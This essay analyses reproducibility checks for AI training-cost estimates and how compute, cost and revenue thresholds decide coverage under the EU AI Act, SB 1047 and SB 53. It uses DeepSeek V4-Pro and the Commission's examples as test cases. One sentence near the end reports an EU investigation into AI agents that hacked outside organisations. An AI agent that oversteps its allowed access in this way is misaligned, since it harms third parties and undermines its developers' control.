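The American Economic Association introduced a data policy at its main journal in 2005. At first it relied on authors to comply, and staff did little more than confirm that authors had uploaded their files. According to *Reproducibility in Economics* (2023), the association later found that the data and code were often incomplete and the documentation insufficient, and concluded that it needed skilled staff.

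The economist Lars Vilhuber became the American Economic Association's first data editor in 2018, and his team at Cornell University started checking papers in September 2019. After a journal has conditionally accepted a paper, a student tries to reproduce its results from the authors' files. The authors then receive the student's report, which lists what to fix before publication.

The AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing* reports that the team has received 2,791 manuscripts and written 4,470 reports, or about 1.6 per manuscript. The team handles around 400 articles a year. Undergraduates do almost all the checks after about 20 hours of training, and 201 have taken part so far.

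The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* also covers data that authors can't release. The editors can waive some requirements if the reason is beyond the authors' control, but the published article must mention the exception, and the authors still have to tell the data editor where the data came from. A similar rule would suit estimates based on confidential sources. SemiAnalysis could show its chip counts and the origin of each count to one trusted person, who would confirm that they lead to its $1.6 billion estimate without revealing who supplied them.

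Published research in economics now reproduces fairly well. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026), a study in Nature, found that more than 85% of published claims were computationally reproducible. That figure covers both fields, so it doesn't isolate the data editor's contribution. When the researchers reanalysed the data in other reasonable ways, 72% of the statistically significant results remained significant and pointed in the same direction. Re-running the code would not have revealed that the other results depended on the choice of analysis.

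### What the same checks would cost here

*Economics of Research Reproducibility* (2022) estimates that the highest level of reproducibility in economics could cost $365 per paper, or $146,000 for 400 articles a year. If outside analysts published 50 reports on training costs a year, checking them all at that price would cost about $18,000. Computing would add almost nothing, because a cost estimate can be re-run on a laptop without retraining the model.

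Checking the inputs in Epoch AI's database would take longer, because someone has to open the source of each value. The database holds 1,429 estimates of training compute. At half an hour each, checking them all would take about 715 hours, or 18 weeks of full-time work, and cost roughly $36,000 at $50 an hour. The database gains about 400 models a year. If 38% of them still get a compute estimate, checking the new estimates would take about 80 hours and cost about $4,000 a year.

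An experienced editor's salary would probably cost more than all of this. The association pays for its editor and the student workers, while Cornell contributes tuition waivers and computing. Even there, the money is not secure, and Vilhuber expects the association to cut his budget.

Software may do some of the checking. In 2026 the American Economic Association's journals began using an AI tool for technical checks on papers likely to be invited for revision, according to the association's *Member Announcement*. A similar tool could compare a cost estimate's text with its code and flag contradictions, such as the two costs that Cottier and colleagues give for BLOOM.

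A journal's authority is harder to copy than its budget. Economists fix their files because the journal won't publish the article otherwise, but an analyst with a website can publish without a journal's approval. *Economics of Research Reproducibility* proves that even journals can end up with too little reproducibility when they compete for authors. Analysts have a similar incentive to skip checks when they compete to publish the first estimate for a new model.

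Publishers that reuse the estimates are in a better position to insist on reproducibility. Stanford HAI and Our World in Data could each ask for the code and a dated copy of the data, and have someone re-run the code, before publishing an estimate. Both set their own publication schedules, so a delay of a week or two would do little harm. The analyst could still post the estimate, marked as unchecked, on the day the model is released.

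## Laws that turn on an estimate of compute or cost

The European Union and California both use training compute to decide which AI developers must follow their strictest rules, which can carry fines. Developers calculate the compute themselves, using the same formulas as outside analysts, so an assumption about utilization can determine whether a law applies.

### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still contains the threshold, and the existing duties of general-purpose model developers remain in force, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.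 Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate training compute. They don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A developer should make its first estimate before the main pretraining run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must give the figure to two significant digits and describe how it made the estimate, including any approximations. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer only has to keep monitoring its compute.

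A developer that crosses the threshold can still argue that its model is not among the most advanced. It has to supply the evidence, and pointing to its own safety measures is not enough.

Developers may use any method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The Commission expects them to document the method, the assumptions and the uncertainties. An analyst must publish the same information, among other things, to make a cost estimate reproducible. But this documentation is for a regulator, and the Commission must keep what it collects confidential to protect trade secrets. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

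The guidelines describe the two usual methods, which are counting a model's operations and multiplying chip-hours by speed and utilization. They also count every operation equally, whatever its number format, an issue that causes trouble in outside estimates. Because chips are about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can reach the threshold for about half the money.

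Estimating before training is hard because the plan may change. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pretraining. They also want clearer rules on how certain a developer must be that it will cross the threshold.

### Which operations count

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It gives examples on both sides:

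| Developers should count | Developers need not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety testing |
| Generating private synthetic data (training data produced by a model), including samples they throw away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters they merge into the new one | Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach the new one |
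| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

This scope is wider than pretraining but much narrower than a developer's whole research effort. A figure in a European filing could therefore differ from Epoch AI's estimate for the same model even if both were correct.

The exclusion of parent models matters most for small models trained on the outputs of large ones. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, never releases it, and uses its outputs to train a smaller model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model stays below the threshold unless generating those outputs took at least another 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

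The Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk by decision, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. One criterion is training compute, which the Commission can measure in FLOP or infer from other variables, including the estimated cost of training. An outside analyst's cost estimate could therefore become evidence in such a decision, although the Act sets no threshold in euros for training cost.

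### DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 3% below the line

DeepSeek's V4-Pro is a good test of these rules, because the usual formula puts its pretraining just below the threshold. Other ways of counting give different answers:

| Method | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Six per active parameter per token | 9.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Attention added, at the same share as in DeepSeek-V3 | 1.09 × 10^25 | Yes |
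| No attention, but 4 trillion private synthetic tokens | 1.01 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same synthetic tokens, publicly accessible | 9.7 × 10^24 | No |
| 7.9 million chip-hours at 30% utilization | 8.4 × 10^24 | No |
| 7.9 million chip-hours at 40% utilization | 1.12 × 10^25 | Yes |

The attention row uses the 13% that DeepSeek's engineers added for V3. V4-Pro has a different design, so its attention share could be smaller, but any share above about 3% would put it over the threshold.

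The synthetic data are hypothetical. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters would cross the threshold after generating roughly 3 trillion tokens. If the developer kept one token in ten, the synthetic text would make up less than 1% of the training data. Making that text public would bring the total back down. This gives developers near the threshold an odd but possibly useful reason to share data.

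The last two rows assume that V4-Pro trained at V3's speed on the same chips. Someone who knew only the chip-hours and used Epoch AI's typical range for utilization, 30–50%, would get between 8.4 × 10^24 and 1.40 × 10^25. DeepSeek knows its own utilization and data, so it can settle most of these questions. Outsiders can't tell from the public figures whether the model is above or below the threshold.

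With the permitted error of 30%, an estimate can also be below the threshold when the true value is above it. For example, an estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 is compatible with a true value of up to 1.26 × 10^25. Developers have to notify the Commission only when their estimate is above the threshold, so the Commission may never see the estimates just below it, which most need checking.

Reinforcement learning can make an even bigger difference. Reflection AI's Beam used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in pretraining, followed by four weeks of reinforcement learning on some 10,500 chips. The Commission's general rule seems to include this stage, along with the answers the model generates as it learns. If these were the same type of chip and all of them ran throughout, the 5–20% utilization range for reinforcement learning in Denain and Wu's main text gives a total of 6.2 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25. The 1–10%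 range in their appendix gives 3.9 to 9.0 × 10^24, entirely below the threshold. The inconsistency between the two ranges could therefore change an outsider's view of whether the presumption applies.

### When another developer's silence lowers the limit

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also takes on the duties of a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't know or estimate the original's training compute, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold.

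Austria's regulator, RTR, for example, puts the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Anyone can check this against what Meta published, since six times 405 billion parameters times about 15 trillion tokens is 3.6 × 10^25. By RTR's figure, a company could use almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP modifying the model before the rule applied. If Meta had published nothing and no estimate were possible, the limit would be 3.3 × 10^24, about a quarter as much.

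A company that modifies a closed model through its developer's service could cite a well-documented, public third-party estimate to justify the higher limit. The guidelines don't specify how good that estimate would have to be.

### The Commission's own examples

The guidelines also treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text. To justify this threshold, the Commission calculated the training compute of eight models with roughly a billion parameters. After a public consultation, it dropped several smaller research models from the examples because non-commercial groups had trained them. Dropping them changed the threshold and therefore the law's reach.

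The Commission shows its arithmetic but doesn't name the eight models, so readers can repeat the calculations but can't look up the inputs or judge whether the models are typical.

One of the Commission's examples looks wrong by a factor of at least three. Model H has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 H100 GPU-hours to train. The Commission assumes 50% utilization and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the Commission's other formula, that much compute would require about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the 36 trillion that is the most in any other example. With 36 trillion tokens, the formula gives 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and utilization would be about 17%.

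The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as chip-hours that include running a larger model to teach the smaller one. Both figures are above 10^23, so the classification stays the same. But a discrepancy of this size near 10^25 could change a model's legal status, and the developer would be using a method that the Commission itself had demonstrated.

### Dollars in California's SB 1047

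SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have made the cost of training a legal test. It would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at the "average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". The developer would have had to assess that cost "reasonably". The bill's text is available in AGORA, an online collection of AI legislation, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

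According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an earlier version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. It had no cost threshold. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* criticised the later amendment for requiring models to meet both a compute and a cost threshold, since a model could then avoid coverage by falling below either one.

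The compute and cost tests were close enough that the assumptions behind a cost estimate could determine whether the bill applied. At 40% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, 10^26 operations on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic would cost $140 million and the bill would apply, but at 50% and $1.50 they would cost $84 million and it would not. Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout would halve the first estimate to $70 million, also below the limit, without changing the number of operations.

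The bill also did not name a price index. A developer could have argued that "average market prices" meant an hourly index, a monthly median or the rates in long contracts, and each reading could be reasonable. Suppose the relevant price was $1.25 just before the 40% rise in H100 rents in spring 2026. A run started then would have cost $88 million, while the same run started after the rise would have cost $123 million.

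Over time, cheaper computing could have removed more and more models from the bill's scope. If cloud prices fell by 28% a year, the rate at which Cottier and colleagues assume hardware loses value, the cost of the $140 million run would drop below $100 million after about a year. Starting in 2027, the state could have changed the compute threshold but not the dollar threshold, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. The bill also raised the dollar threshold with inflation, which would have widened the gap between the threshold and the falling cost of a run.

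SB 1047 would also have used cost to set penalties. A court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30% for later violations. For the $140 million run, the maximum penalties would have been $14 million and $42 million. A trial could have been the most thorough check any training cost estimate has received, because the state and the developer would have had opposite interests in the result.

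The bill required developers to keep enough detail about their safety tests for third parties to replicate the procedure, but it had no similar rule for the cost assessment that determined whether the bill applied.

### Revenue instead of cost in SB 53

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) reports. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the training cost criterion. Instead, the law's strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators added a revenue test, then set at $100 million, to avoid burdening smaller startups.

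| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Money | No test | Over $100 million in training compute | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the strictest duties |
| Later training | Counts if it improves capabilities | A fine-tuned version counts as a new model above 3 × 10^25 and $10 million | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes count |
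| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

New York's RAISE Act also applies only to large developers of frontier models, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

Compute and money solve different problems for a legislator. The Commission chose compute for its guidelines because compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. It acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Money is a better guide to who can afford to comply, and revenue works better for this than training cost because a company already has to calculate it for its accounts.

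Of revenue, compute and cost at cloud prices, revenue is the easiest for an outsider to check, at least when the company publishes audited accounts. Compute comes next if the developer has disclosed the model's size and training data. Cost at cloud prices is the hardest, because the analyst may also have to assume a utilization rate and choose a price.

Under any of these laws, it is difficult to determine from outside whether a closed model exceeds the threshold. Even with Epoch AI's most reliable label, Confident, an outside estimate would have to exceed 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP before its entire 90% interval was above the European threshold. Very large models are easier to classify. Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 would have to be five times too high for the model to fall below California's threshold.

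SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their compute. Their public reports must cover items such as release dates, languages, intended uses and, for large developers, assessments of catastrophic risk. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. To make that easier to verify, it could recommend that developers publish the compute figure and how they calculated it.

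### Confidential filings and public records

Confidential filing can produce numbers where public disclosure has failed. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on the computing indicators in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. A developer that won't tell its competitors how many chips it used may tell a regulator, especially if a misleading answer can lead to a fine. The developer can also use its own measurements of utilization, which is usually the quantity outside analysts are least sure of. For a closed model, the filed estimate is therefore likely to be more accurate than any public estimate.

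The accuracy of a confidential filing depends on the developer and a small number of officials. Any reader could find the apparently misplaced decimal point in Google's Primer paper, because the inputs were public. If the same mistake appeared in a confidential filing, the AI Office would have to catch it. Analysts also couldn't use the filing to test their own methods, so estimates for other models wouldn't improve. Even from a public list of the models above the threshold, they would learn only that each one used more than 10^25 FLOP.

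Developers could publish the total compute, the method and the list of included stages, and give the chip counts and utilization only to the regulator. A total to two significant digits doesn't reveal how large a model is or how much data it used, because many combinations of the two give the same product. Competitors would learn roughly how much computing the developer had committed, which is a real disadvantage, but they can often estimate that already. Readers still couldn't reproduce the number, but they would know what it covered and could compare it with their own estimates.

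### What regulators have checked so far

In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Some covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and missing summaries of training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The article doesn't mention compute estimates. In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

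As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have publicly challenged a developer's compute estimate, though the confidentiality rules could hide a private challenge. The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expected companies to have checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk, and that it sent extra questions to those whose models did. The office must therefore have had some way to identify those models, but it is not known whether it relied on developers' filings, its own calculations or public estimates.
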